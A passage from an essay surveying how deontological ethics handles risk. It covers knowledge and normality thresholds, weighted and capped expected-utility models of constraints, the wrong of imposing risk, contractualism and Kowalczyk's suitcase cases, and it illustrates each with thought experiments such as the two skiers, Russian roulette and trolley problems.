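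He also considers an objection about stakes. A man charges children to pet his llama, Larry, and knows that Larry doesn't spit. A girl called Laura hates being spat on, but since Larry won't spit, the man may let her pet Larry. The man then learns that Laura has an allergy, and llama spit would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. Now it seems wrong to let her near Larry, although the man has learned nothing new about Larry's behaviour. Someone who multiplies probabilities by harms can easily explain this.

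Tenenbaum replies that the man may have lost his knowledge because the stakes are higher. Some philosophers have independently defended this idea. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that what people know depends partly on their interests. But if people need stronger evidence to know that a worse harm won't happen, then whether they know it depends on the same two factors that a multiplier would use, the harm's probability and its severity. That makes the two approaches look more alike than Tenenbaum suggests, although his does not require a precise exchange rate between probability and severity.

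### Series of acts

The strict rule works for two skiers only if knowledge about each gives knowledge about both, and this kind of inference is doubtful over a long series of cases. Tenenbaum imagines a soldier who is determined to kill only people he knows to be culpable aggressors. Suppose he has this knowledge every time he fires, but 0.5% of judgements like his are wrong. Over 200 shots, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Before the war, he therefore doesn't know that he will kill only aggressors, so it seems he isn't permitted to go. But if he considers only one target at a time, he apparently does nothing wrong. Tenenbaum thinks it would be absurd for the permissibility of his actions to depend on which way he thinks about them.

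His solution is that a series of acts can itself be an act, with its own moral status. For example, a man sometimes takes his dog to work, where one of his colleagues is allergic to dogs, though he doesn't know which one. The dog could make her ill only if they got stuck in a lift together, so the risk is trivial. The man then becomes the lift operator, and the dog rides up and down with him all day. No single trip is riskier than before, but bringing the dog every day endangers his colleague. If she had fallen ill after one of the dog's occasional visits, he could have apologised and called it a tragic coincidence, but once he is the lift operator, she could reply that it was likely to happen sooner or later.

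Tenenbaum therefore accepts that each act in a series can be permissible when the whole series isn't, and he regards this as an advantage. He compares it to cycling to a concert. One ride may be worth the danger, but someone who gets a job at the concert hall could reasonably decide against cycling there every day for ten years and still cycle there now and then.

This is convincing for the dog and the bicycle, because no single trip matters much and it is easy to skip some. The skiers are different, because sparing either one means letting ten people die.

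Dividing up a risk doesn't always produce a different kind of act. Pulling the trigger of a six-chamber gun with four bullets has a 66.7% chance of firing it. Pulling the triggers of six such guns with one bullet each has a 66.5% chance of firing at least one. Doing this to Mary with the six guns, one after another, seems no better than doing it with the one. By contrast, Tenenbaum says that declaring war is essentially different from fighting in one, and that setting up a court system is essentially different from holding a trial. These examples seem right, but he doesn't provide a general test for when a series counts as a new kind of act.

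He also objects to the person-by-person threshold, using a case much like Huemer's randomly chosen city. In his case, driving to buy running shoes would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world, although each person's risk is only about one in seven billion. The drive is a single act rather than a series of small ones.

### Normic risk

Smith keeps probabilities but argues that they are the wrong measure for deciding which risks to ignore. He instead uses *normic* risk. The more explanation an outcome would need, given the agent's evidence, the more abnormal it is and the lower its normic risk. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness or tampering with the brakes. A fatal accident would need less explanation if the driver were drunk, so its normic risk would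 be higher.

In that case normic risk and probability rise together. But normic risk can also be high when probability is low. Suppose a woman spends an hour without protection in a quarantine facility for a contagious disease, and has an 80% chance of infection. That averages about 0.02% per second. If she could ignore any risk that small, she could ignore the risk in each second in turn, and so ignore the whole 80%. But because the disease is contagious and she took no precautions, infection in a given second needs no more explanation than infection during the hour, so the normic risk is as high for each second as for the hour.

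Smith represents this with a scale of abnormality, *ab*, which is 0 for the most normal outcomes and higher for outcomes that need more explanation. If two outcomes exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Abnormality follows a different rule:

ab(*X* or *Y*) = the lower of ab(*X*) and ab(*Y*)

"*X* or *Y*" is true only if *X* is true or *Y* is, so it needs only as much explanation as whichever of them needs less. This matters for the official deciding on a speed limit, who, going by probability, could ignore the risk of careless pedestrians on weekdays and the same risk at weekends, but not the combined risk. The abnormality figures here are illustrative.

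| Possibility | Probability | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Careless on weekdays | 0.7% | 3 |
| Careless at weekends | 0.7% | 3 |
| One or the other | Up to 1.4% | 3 |
| What she may ignore | Anything below 1% | Anything above 2 |

If risks are measured by abnormality, she may ignore the combined risk if she may ignore each of its parts. The same is true of the skiers. If the written plans make each man's innocence highly abnormal, then the possibility that at least one of them is innocent is equally abnormal, and the shooter may ignore it no matter how many bullets she uses.

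Abnormality can't replace probability completely, because outcomes with different probabilities can be equally abnormal. If the fatal reactions to the doctor's three medications are random, they all have an abnormality of 0, and she needs the probabilities to see that the third medication is much safer than the first. Smith therefore uses both measures. The agent first sets aside outcomes whose abnormality exceeds a limit, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes and applies the two-level ranking. This lets her drive to the pharmacy, since a fatal accident would be abnormal enough to ignore.

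The method also avoids many of the problems that arise from how finely an agent describes the outcomes. Every act has at least one outcome with an abnormality of 0, so she can never ignore all of them. A finer description can sometimes change what she ignores, but Smith proves that these changes stop once each outcome contains only equally abnormal possibilities.

Smith is much stricter about the poisonous pills. When the choice is random, picking a poisonous pill needs no more explanation than picking any other, so the agent can never ignore that possibility. Smith accepts that this holds even if only one pill in a billion is poisonous. The agent may not hand over a pill to cure a headache, although she may drive to the pharmacy, which on his figures is ten times more likely to kill someone. Someone with a consistent concern for human life would surely favour handing over the pill.

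Very large numbers of ordinary risks also raise a difficulty. Suppose a country's drivers make 100 million short trips a week, each with a one-in-100-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The chance of at least one death is about 63%. If a fatal accident on any given trip has an abnormality of 3, then by Smith's rule so does a death somewhere in the country, and the transport minister may ignore something that will probably happen. If instead a death somewhere in the country is normal, with an abnormality of 0, then a fatal accident on at least one of the trips must also have an abnormality of 0. If the trips are all alike, the same is true of each trip, so no driver may ignore the risk and they must all stay at home. The rule that solved the accumulation problem therefore rules out what seems true, that a death is abnormal on each trip but normal across the country.

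Smith is troubled that an outcome can be highly probable and still have a low normic risk, and he suggests using a stricter limit when the stakes are high. His theory also never obliges anyone to ignore an abnormal outcome, so a minister could count deaths that individual drivers ignore, which seems sensible. But the minister's reason for counting them would be the number of lives at stake, since the deaths are just as abnormal for the minister as for the drivers.

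### Events without precedent

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an experiment unlike any before it, and some scientists fear that it could kill everyone in the surrounding city. The lenient rule permits the experiment because nobody knows that it will kill them, but the strict rule forbids it if nobody knows that it won't.

Engineers can know that a bridge of an unprecedented design will stand, because they understand the materials and forces involved. But this requires a well-tested theory that covers the new case, and the scientists may disagree about whether they have one. High stakes add a further problem. If a man can lose his knowledge that his llama doesn't spit because he would face lifelong pain if he were wrong, people could lose much better-supported knowledge when a city is at risk. Unless this effect has a limit, there might be almost nothing that people can know is safe when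 the possible harm is terrible enough, however far-fetched the danger.

Tenenbaum's categories may also be hard to apply here. He suspects that driving does not count as endangering people partly because it is essential to so many activities. A new kind of experiment is not essential in this way, so custom is little help in deciding whether it endangers the city or imposes only a trivial risk.

Smith's measure of normality can apply even to unprecedented events, because it depends on whether an event would need special explanation, not on how often such events happen. If the disease in the quarantine facility were new and nobody had ever entered before, an unprotected visitor's infection would still need no special explanation. The test is whether the evidence describes a process that would ordinarily lead to the harm.

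When scientists disagree about the process, Smith's measure tends to favour caution. Suppose one theory implies that the experiment would destroy the city as a matter of course, and it would not be very surprising if the theory were true. The destruction of the city then needs no more explanation than the truth of the theory, so the laboratory cannot ignore the risk, even if the theory has only a 1% chance of being correct. The laboratory may ignore the risk if the theory is so far-fetched that its truth would need a great deal of explanation. Smith assumes that any two possibilities can be compared by how much explanation they need. This is easy enough for a drunk driver and a sober one, but the scientists could disagree about how surprising it would be for the theory to be true, and they have no record of similar experiments to settle it.

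## Moderate constraints and limits on the value of benefits

Expected utility theory can easily compare a small risk with a smaller one, while rules based on knowledge or normality have trouble doing so. The usual obstacle to applying the theory to constraints is that if killing is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. A moderate deontologist can avoid this by giving killing a large but finite weight. An absolutist can do the same if she also limits the value of benefits.

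### Killing as a thousand deaths

Suppose someone thinks that she may kill an innocent person only if doing so would save at least a thousand others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty suggests modelling this view by counting each death she fails to prevent as −1 and each killing she commits as −1,000. In Transplant, the surgeon compares −5 with −1,000 and doesn't kill the healthy patient. She does the same if murderers threaten the five, because other people's murders count only as deaths she failed to prevent. She may kill the patient if doing so would save 1,001 people.

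When an act only risks killing someone, the model multiplies this weight by the probability of killing, as Huemer proposed. A 10% chance of killing counts as a hundred deaths and a 1% chance as ten. The constraint weakens in proportion to the probability, with no threshold at which it starts or stops applying.

Moderates have good reasons to like this. It gives consistent advice about the two skiers, and it means that Tarsney's series of steps from a 1% risk to killing ten named people no longer threatens their view. If each 1% risk saves eleven people, a thousand such risks save 11,000 people but lead to ten expected killings, which the moderate counts as 10,000 deaths. She may therefore take every one of those risks. She may also kill ten named people to save 11,000, but moderates already accept trades of that kind.

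Lazar argues that deontologists need some way of weighing killing against other things. He imagines an explosion that would save a national park from mining but kill an innocent person. Someone who thinks the park's beauty and the person's life can't be compared must say the same about the park and any risk of killing, however small. If the park mattered more than a 1% risk of killing, for example, it would matter more than a hundredth of a killing. A killing would then matter less than a hundred such parks, so the two could be compared after all. Since nearly every act carries some risk of killing, someone who rejects such comparisons could hardly choose anything.

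Showing that the weight should fall linearly with the probability is harder. The philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Milne asked why an extra 1% chance of some outcome should matter more when added to a 10% chance than when added to a 90% chance. Lazar agrees with their conclusion but calls this "table-thumping". He argues instead that expected utility is the product of probability and utility, so adjusting the utility can produce any verdict that adjusting the probability could. If a risk seems to deserve more or less weight because of something that matters morally, the adjustment belongs in the utility, because utilities represent what matters while probabilities represent evidence.

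### What a weight leaves out

Tarsney objected that this kind of discounting gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing doesn't usually think that saving enough other people would justify killing a stranger, but the model implies that it would. A threshold of a thousand lives saved is high enough to work like a prohibition in most cases, but at a 1% risk of killing, the threshold falls to ten. Because real acts are seldom certain to kill, the lower thresholds will mostly be the ones that apply.

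Raising the weight doesn't help, because it makes the view too strict about small risks. If an agent would refuse to kill one person to save a million, a killing must count for at least a million deaths, so a 1% chance of killing counts for at least 10,000 deaths. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, finds it very implausible that someone should refuse to save many lives solely because of a 1% chance of violating a constraint. He guesses that constraints exist because certain acts set the agent's will against a basic good, such as the life of an innocent person. On this view, an agent sets her will against that good if she is very likely to violate the constraint, but not if she is unlikely to.

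Unlike multiplying by the probability, this would explain why a near-certain killing seems different in kind from a slight risk of killing. But many probabilities lie between "very likely" and "unlikely". Unless Pruss can say when an agent begins to set her will against a life, he needs a threshold as much as Jackson and Smith's absolutist did.

Even a weight of a thousand has an awkward implication for the driver who wants to fetch painkillers. Suppose a death is as bad as a million headaches. With the weight, a killing is as bad as a billion headaches, so a one-in-100-million chance of killing a pedestrian counts as ten. She may then drive to the pharmacy for eleven friends with headaches, but not for one. Without the weight, the risk would count as only a hundredth of a headache, and she could go for one friend.

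Lazar's view of wrongful killing suggests a solution. He thinks that a soldier who kills an innocent person acts more wrongly the more likely it was, when he fired, that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk shows the victim more disrespect. A deontologist could therefore let the weight of a killing rise with its probability *p*. For example, the weight could be 1 + 999*p*, which is about 1 when the chance is negligible and 1,000 when the killing is certain. The pedestrian's death would then be a tragic accident, not much worse than a death the driver failed to prevent, and the driver could fetch the painkillers for one friend.

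This formula departs from the standard theory, in which an outcome's utility does not depend on its probability. It also brings back a milder form of the accumulation problem. Under it, one act with an 11.5% chance of killing someone counts as about thirteen deaths. Three acts that each have a 4% chance of killing him carry the same total risk, but they count as fewer than five deaths if the agent weighs them one at a time.

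### A ceiling on benefits

An absolutist can't accept any finite weight, because enough lives would outweigh it. Probability also makes it harder for her to maintain that some benefits are too trivial to count against a life. Lazar describes a choice between treating a man who may die and treating people who may get headaches. If the man will certainly die without treatment, the headaches don't count. But if there is a 1% chance that he would recover by himself, there is a 1% chance that the headaches matter, so they should count at 1% of their normal weight. Suppose a death is as bad as a million headaches. The 99% chance of his death then counts as 990,000 headaches, while a hundred million headaches, discounted to 1%, count as a million, so the agent should leave him untreated although he is almost certain to die.

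In *Axiological absolutism and risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Their example of absolutism is the claim that it is always better to save a life than to prevent any number of mild headaches. According to the Stanford entry, they and Black, in *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020), represent such claims with bounded value, which grows with quantity but never passes a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling on lesser benefits is below the value of the more important consideration, no quantity of them can outweigh it when it is certain to be at stake. Since every value is finite, they can still outweigh a small enough risk to it.

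Lee-Stronach illustrates this in his doctoral thesis with a donor who has $1,000. Saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing headaches approaches 10 as more are cured but never reaches it. One charity gives out mosquito nets that are almost all defective, so her donation would have only a 1% chance of saving a life and an expected value of 0.1. Another charity would reliably cure enough headaches to be worth about 5, so she should give to that one. If the nets were certain to save a life, she should give to the net charity, however many headaches she could cure instead. She doesn't have to ignore any small probabilities to reach these answers.

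But the ceiling in this example may be too high for many absolutists. A 99% chance of saving a life is worth 9.9, so enough headaches would outweigh it. With a ceiling of 1, headaches could outweigh a chance of saving a life only if that chance was below 10%.

The Stanford entry represents an absolute constraint against killing by capping the value of saving lives at 100 and counting the killing of an innocent person as −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, because no benefit can outweigh the killing. A probability *p* of killing counts as −1,000*p*, so a risk below 10% is acceptable if it saves enough people, and a risk of 10% or more never is. This risk threshold is the cap divided by the badness of the violation, so it would be 1% for a more serious violation that counted as −10,000.

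How many people must a risky act save? That depends on how quickly the value of saving them levels off. One simple formula with the right ceiling gives saving *n* people a value of

V(*n*) = 100*n* / (*n* + 100)

The first life saved is worth just under 1, so killing is still about a thousand times as bad as failing to save one person. Saving a hundred people is worth 50, and saving ten thousand is worth about 99. The agent may take a risk *p* of killing someone if V(*n*) is greater than 1,000*p*, that is, if *n* is greater than 1,000*p* / (1 − 10*p*). The moderate requires only that *n* be greater than 1,000*p*.

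| Chance of killing one person | Moderate must save more than | Absolutist with a ceiling must save more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10 | 11.1 |
| 5% | 50 | 100 |
| 9% | 90 | 900 |
| 9.9% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 100 | No number is enough |
| 100% | 1,000 | No number is enough |

The two views nearly agree about small risks but differ more as the risk approaches 10%. The required benefit rises steeply before that limit, so a 9.9% risk already requires a benefit of thousands of lives. This answers Tarsney's complaint about sharp lines much better than vagueness does. But the 10% limit is no less arbitrary than before, because the question of why it isn't 5% becomes the question of why killing is ten times as bad as the ceiling on the value of benefits, rather than twenty.

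### Trouble near the ceiling

The accumulation problem returns because each life saved is worth less than the one before. Suppose two skiers each have a 0.9% chance of being innocent, and shooting each would save a different ten people. On the formula above, saving ten people is worth 9.09 and the risk counts as 9, so the agent may shoot either skier alone. Saving twenty people is worth only 16.67, while the two risks together count as 18, so she may not kill both with one bullet. With two bullets, the answer depends on whether the first ten people still count when she considers the second shot.

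Lee-Stronach raises the same difficulty about his donor. After curing headaches with her first $1,000, she receives another $1,000. If the headaches she has already cured count, curing more is worth only about 0.001, and she should buy the unreliable nets. If they don't, curing more is still worth 5. But if the count restarted with every choice, a donation would be worth more when she paid it in instalments, which is absurd. If it never restarted, the value of curing a headache today could depend on how many headaches people have cured throughout history.

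His tentative solution is to count choices together when the people they affect have competing claims over time. If the donor keeps curing headaches instead of helping the same malaria sufferer, the sufferer's complaint grows, so the earlier cures should count. If a different person is now at risk of malaria, the count starts afresh. This is plausible for charity, but it doesn't obviously help with the skiers. Each skier's claim seems to compete only with the claims of the people below him, until the shooter has to kill both skiers or neither. So the shooter could be permitted to kill the two men separately but not together.

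Hawthorne and colleagues think that limiting the value of insignificant things looks more promising than making lives infinitely more important, but conclude that it "poses myriad problems". In an example Barrington adapts from an unpublished draft of theirs, Gary is choosing a car for his trip to work. One car removes so much carbon from the air that the trip is expected to save a life, but it costs a dollar more than his ordinary safe car. Gary should obviously spend the dollar.

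Now suppose Gary runs a charity and will save five million people by turning up at work, whichever car he takes. One life saved is worth 1 million, the ceiling on saving lives is 5 million, and a dollar is worth 1. After the first life, less than 4 million in value remains below the ceiling for almost five million other lives, an average of about 0.8 each. The extra life comes last, so it is worth less than that average, and therefore less than the dollar. The ceiling thus implies that Gary should keep the dollar and let someone die. Barrington's own theory, filtered maximization, avoids this result because every life counts in full once an act has passed the filter.

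The ceiling can make constraints against killing far too strict in the same way. Suppose that a million people will be saved whatever the agent does, and that she could save a thousand more by driving to them. On the formula used for the skiers, those thousand lives would add slightly less than 0.00001 to the total. A one-in-100-million chance of killing a pedestrian counts for 0.00001 against driving, so she must stay at home. An agent near the ceiling is hardly freer to make such trips than one who follows the two-level ranking.

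Lee-Stronach's solution might imply that Gary should ignore the five million, who will live either way, because their claims don't compete with anybody's. But ignoring unaffected people leads to a circular ranking of options. Suppose an agent can extend a rescue in steps, each of which saves ten more people and adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance that she kills someone. If she ignores everyone who will be saved either way, the benefit of each step is 9.09 and the added risk counts for 9 against it, so each step improves on the one before. After twelve steps, however, she is taking a 10.8% risk, which no number of lives could justify, so the last step is worse than not starting. Barrington argues more generally that, given some modest assumptions, nobody can hold that a certain amount of one good is better than any amount of another while also ignoring people whom a choice does not affect.

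A ceiling also produces odd attitudes to risk, even when there is no chance that the agent will kill anyone. Suppose a million people are in danger. One plan is certain to save 10,000 of them, picked at random. Another has a 99% chance of saving all of them and a 1% chance of saving nobody. The first plan is worth 99.01 on the formula above and the second is worth 98.99, so the agent should choose the first. That choice gives each person a 1% chance of rescue instead of a 99% chance. It therefore violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

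If no number of deaths can have a value below −100, the agent becomes reckless instead. She will prefer a 99% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of none to the certain death of 10,000 people. Lazar suggests almost the opposite, that people should be more averse to risk when the worst case is really bad.

Perhaps the ceiling should be so high that ordinary rescues never come near it. Suppose it is a million, while the first life saved is still worth about 1. To keep the limit on risk at 10%, killing must count as −10 million. With a formula of the same shape, a 1% chance of killing one person is acceptable only to save more than 111,000 others. The absolutist has avoided the strange results for large numbers by becoming much stricter about small risks, as the moderate did by raising the weight of a killing. If she raises only the ceiling instead, larger risks of killing become acceptable,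 and if the ceiling rises above the weight, even certain killing becomes acceptable if it saves enough people.

### Permission to do less than the best

Most deontologists also think that people may sometimes do less good than they could. In Lazar's example, someone has the last ticket to a play that a friend would enjoy slightly more. Giving the friend the ticket would be generous but isn't required. Standard expected utility theory doesn't generally allow this freedom. Even if the theory gives extra weight to the owner's enjoyment, it still requires her to choose whichever option then has the higher expected utility, unless the two tie.

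Lazar therefore keeps the probabilities and the multiplication but drops the requirement to maximise. He uses three trolley cases to show why:

- A trolley is heading for ten people, and a bystander can save them only by turning it onto two others. She may turn it.
- One trolley is heading for ten people and another for her son. She can stop either without hurting anyone, but not both. She may save her son.
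- A trolley is heading for her son, and she can save him only by turning it onto two people. She may not turn it.

A mother may kill two people to save ten, and she may save her son instead of the ten, but she may not kill the two to save her son. If reasons had only one kind of strength, the first two verdicts would suggest that saving the ten matters more than not killing the two, and that saving her son matters at least as much as saving the ten. It would then follow that she may kill the two to save her son. Lazar's explanation is that reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason's justifying strength helps to make an act permissible, and its requiring strength helps to make it wrong not to act. The reason to save ten people can therefore be strong enough to justify killing two without being strong enough to require a mother to let her son die.

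One of his rules, COST, permits an act if nothing else would be better in expectation, or if every better option would either require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only because it benefits her. This fits the theatre ticket case well, but it is less clear how it applies to the trolley cases. In the second and third cases, the bystander would lose her son by doing what is better. Saving the ten must matter at least as much as not killing the two, or turning the trolley in the first case would be wrong. If losing her son is too much to ask for the sake of the ten, it is unclear why it is reasonable to ask for the sake of the two. Presumably it is because she would otherwise have to kill them, but then the judgement of what is reasonable already includes the constraint.

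His other rule, RJ, is more general. It permits an act if there are no requiring reasons against it, or if the justifying and requiring reasons for it together outweigh the requiring reasons against it. The weight of each reason is first multiplied by its probability. Illustrative figures show how RJ gives the right verdict in all three cases.

| Act | Requiring reasons against | All reasons in favour | Verdict |
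|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley onto two people to save ten | 60 | 80 | Permissible |
| Save her son and not the ten | 20 | 40 | Permissible |
| Turn the trolley onto two people to save her son | 60 | 40 | Wrong |

The reasons for saving the ten add up to 80, but only 20 of that has requiring strength, so a parent's reasons to save her child outweigh that 20. The parent's reasons cannot outweigh the constraint against killing the two, which has a requiring strength of 60.

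Now suppose that the two people on the side track might jump clear together. If the trolley has a 50% chance of killing both, the reasons against turning it fall to 30, and the bystander may turn it to save her son. On these figures, she may do so whenever the chance of killing them is below two in three, which seems very lenient. But any figure between 20 and 60 for saving her son would give the same three verdicts. At 21, the limit would be 35%, and at 59 it would be about 98%. From the cases in which everything is certain, we can learn only which reasons outweigh which, but how much risk the bystander may take also depends on how much stronger those reasons are.

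## Whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong

Lazar's rules, like the earlier weighted models, multiply the reason against killing by the chance of killing, so the reason shrinks in proportion to the risk. Many philosophers think there is a separate duty not to endanger people, which someone can break without hurting anyone.

### A sleeper who escapes unhurt

The two answers have different implications for cases of pure risk imposition, where someone exposes another person to a chance of harm and the harm never happens. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. He puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out.

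On both answers, the man acted wrongly. A one-in-six chance of killing counts for a sixth of a killing, which easily outweighs his amusement. But this explains only why he should not have taken the gamble. Once the chamber turns out to be empty, the result is no worse than if he had fired a toy gun. If there is a separate duty not to impose risks, he wronged the sleeper by pulling the trigger, even though the chamber was empty.

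The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty explains that the second answer conflicts with expected utility theory, which gives an outcome the same utility however likely the alternatives were. Describing the outcome as "unhurt after a one-in-six chance of death" and giving it a lower utility would avoid the conflict, but then we could no longer derive the value of a risky act from the values of riskless ones, which is what made the theory useful.

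Smith sees three signs that the man infringed the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a witness could have used force to stop it, and a court could punish it. He thinks all three remain if the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded. Making toast, by contrast, has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The last column uses the earlier assumption that a killing is as bad as a billion headaches.

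| Act | Chance of killing | Share of the duty, in headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette with one revolver | 1 in 6 | About 167 million |
| Roulette with 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | About 1,667 |
| Making toast | 1 in 10 billion (illustrative) | 0.1 |

If only shares matter, the man may play with 100,000 revolvers as long as a few thousand spectators enjoy it enough, which seems plainly wrong. A defender of shares could refuse to count pleasure in someone else's danger, but Smith gives a version in which the pleasure is innocent. The man's toaster is broken, and a stranger will make him a slice of toast if he plays. He still may not play, and it's hard to believe that toast for two thousand people would change this.

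A serious benefit might justify imposing a risk. If the stranger would cure a dying child, many people would let the man play with 100,000 revolvers, where the risk is smaller, but not with one. So a separate duty not to impose risks would have to allow for the size of the risk as well.

It is also unclear what the man did to the sleeper, who is no worse off. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) describes a popular reply, the Harm View, on which a risk is itself a harm. Some of its supporters say that a risk frustrates the desire to be safe. Others compare a risk to a hidden trap, which removes a safe path even if nobody steps there. Neither idea fits this case well. The sleeper wants to be safe because he doesn't want to be shot, and he wasn't shot. He also wasn't choosing between paths. Oddly, the view also implies that if two people suffer identical electric shocks,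 one after a 50% risk and the other after a 25% risk, the first suffered more harm overall.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, connect the wrong of imposing a risk with domination, the power that one person holds over another. This account fits the sleeper better, because someone can have power over whether he lives without making his life go worse.

### Why there is no right against every risk

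The simplest separate duty would give everyone a right against any risk of harm, which would let the man's neighbours forbid him to make toast. In *Between absolutism and efficiency*, Keating (2019) notes, while discussing the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, that a serious ban on endangering people would rule out driving, cycling and perhaps even walking.

A right against only high risks would allow people to make toast. But if the limit were one in 500,000, it would also allow Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers. An example from David McCarthy shows a further problem. A landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream would have a one-in-a-million chance. Under the same limit, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights, although dumping in the river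 is about 63% likely to harm somebody. The person-by-person threshold has the same fault. Counting shares gives a better answer, since the expected number of people harmed is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river.

McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, but he denies that infringing a right is always wrong. For example, someone who falls suddenly ill may take a stranger's medicine without permission if it is the only way to survive. On this view, using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond infringes one. But making toast also infringes rights, because it imposes a risk, and its benefit is trivial. Philosophers object that a right isn't worth much if it can give way to so small a benefit, and they call this problem the "cheapening of rights".

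McCarthy distinguishes roulette from toast by saying that the roulette player intends to impose a risk. Smith's broken toaster example counts against this, because the man using the toaster intends only to make breakfast. Smith also imagines a man who uses his toaster solely to put his neighbour at risk. This is spiteful, but the neighbour would hardly be justified in breaking the man's fingers to stop him.

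Smith himself uses his measure of normality to propose that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything abnormal happening. The sleeper's death would not be abnormal however many revolvers there were, but a fatal toaster fire would be. Smith tentatively connects this difference with responsibility, since the roulette player would be fully responsible for the death, while faulty wiring, for example, would be partly to blame for the fire. The proposal separates the two acts better than any probability does, but it faces the same difficulty that his measure had with a whole country's drivers.

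Keating thinks the law already has a middle way between banning risks and weighing them against every kind of benefit. In an American case, a storm knocked a power line onto a telephone wire, and the noise injured a woman named Cooley who was on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its line or hung a basket underneath. The court rejected both precautions because they would have made it more likely that a fallen line would electrocute a pedestrian. Keating points out that the court compared one danger with another, without putting a price on safety. Comparing dangers in this way gives safety priority and still permits some risks, but it doesn't settle whether a driver may endanger pedestrians merely for convenience.

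### Hansson's system of risk-taking

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson focuses on how a risk relates to the person who bears it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry that draws mainly on his work, contrasts two principles. The collectivist principle accepts a risk if it brings a greater benefit to anyone, while the individualist principle accepts it only if that benefit goes to the person at risk. The first allows sacrificing one person for the convenience of many, and the second lets a few people block projects that nearly everyone needs.

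Hansson's own proposal, which the Stanford entry quotes, avoids both extremes. He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip to the airport, but she gains from a system that lets people drive, because it brings her ambulances and groceries and lets her make trips of her own. She would not gain from a system that let others play Russian roulette on her while she slept, however small the risk. The proposal therefore permits driving and forbids roulette without setting a probability threshold.

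Hansson's proposal depends heavily on what counts as the system. A woman who lives beside a motorway and never travels may gain little from roads, but she gains from the economy as a whole. If the system is broad enough, a company could defend almost any hazard by pointing to the benefits of clean water and vaccines. Whether she benefits also depends on what the system is compared with. Today's roads are probably better for her than having no roads, but they may be worse than the same roads with a lower speed limit. The proposal is most convincing if she can compare the system with realistic alternatives, since otherwise it relies almost entirely on the word "equitable" to rule out unjustified risks.

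New activities raise another difficulty. Robert Nozick suggested that driving and mining differ from Russian roulette because they are normal or important in people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be fine even if few people owned toasters, and that roulette would be no better if it were an old custom. Hansson can agree about roulette, since an old custom may do nothing for its victims. But the first person to own a toaster endangers neighbours who don't yet benefit from toasters, so to permit this Hansson has to appeal to a more general practice of letting people try new things.

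### Prospects and results

Contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject, face a similar choice. They usually compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding up many small ones. In an example from T. M. Scanlon that Keating mentions, a fallen transmission tower has trapped a television technician in agony, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. The contractualist would rescue him no matter how many millions of people are watching.

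Suppose a country of ten million people lets everyone drive for convenience. Each person saves an hour a week and has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being killed by someone else's car. *Ex ante* contractualism judges the rule by each person's prospects. Everyone then has reason to accept it, since people already take slightly greater risks to save time, such as cycling to a shop instead of walking. On the *ex post* version, what matters is the result, which is that about ten people die each year so that the others can save an hour a week. If small benefits to different people can't be added together, no driver's convenience can outweigh the objection of a pedestrian who is killed.

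Judging a permission by its results threatens to rule out ordinary activities such as travel, because almost any permission will lead to someone's death if enough people use it. A contractualist could weight the victim's objection by the probability that there will be a victim. A single trip would then be acceptable because it almost certainly won't kill anyone, but a rule permitting all such trips would not be, because someone will almost certainly die under it.

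Judging risks by prospects alone is too lenient. If everyone were equally likely to need an organ one day, a rule that let surgeons kill one randomly chosen healthy person whenever this would save five patients could improve everyone's chance of survival. A deontologist who judged only by prospects would have to accept this rule, which is Transplant as a public policy. She could add a separate constraint against killing people as a means, but then prospects alone would not determine which risks are permissible.

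Compensation might narrow the gap between the two versions. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what Scanlon's theory requires for people who suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from risky activities that greatly benefit society. A cyclist with a broken leg has a weaker objection to a rule that pays for her treatment and lost wages than to one that doesn't. If she is killed, compensation can't weaken her objection in this way, although the rule could still support her children.

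### People in suitcases

Some deontologists permit a normally forbidden act if it improves everyone's chances. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2023) calls this ex-ante deontology and argues that it goes wrong when choices are spread over time. The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* retells Kowalczyk's cases.

In the usual footbridge case, a trolley will kill two people unless someone pushes a third person off a bridge into its path. Most deontologists forbid this. Suppose instead that all three people are in closed suitcases, and nobody knows who is on the bridge. Pushing the suitcase on the bridge lowers each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three. All three would want the agent to push, so ex-ante deontology permits it.

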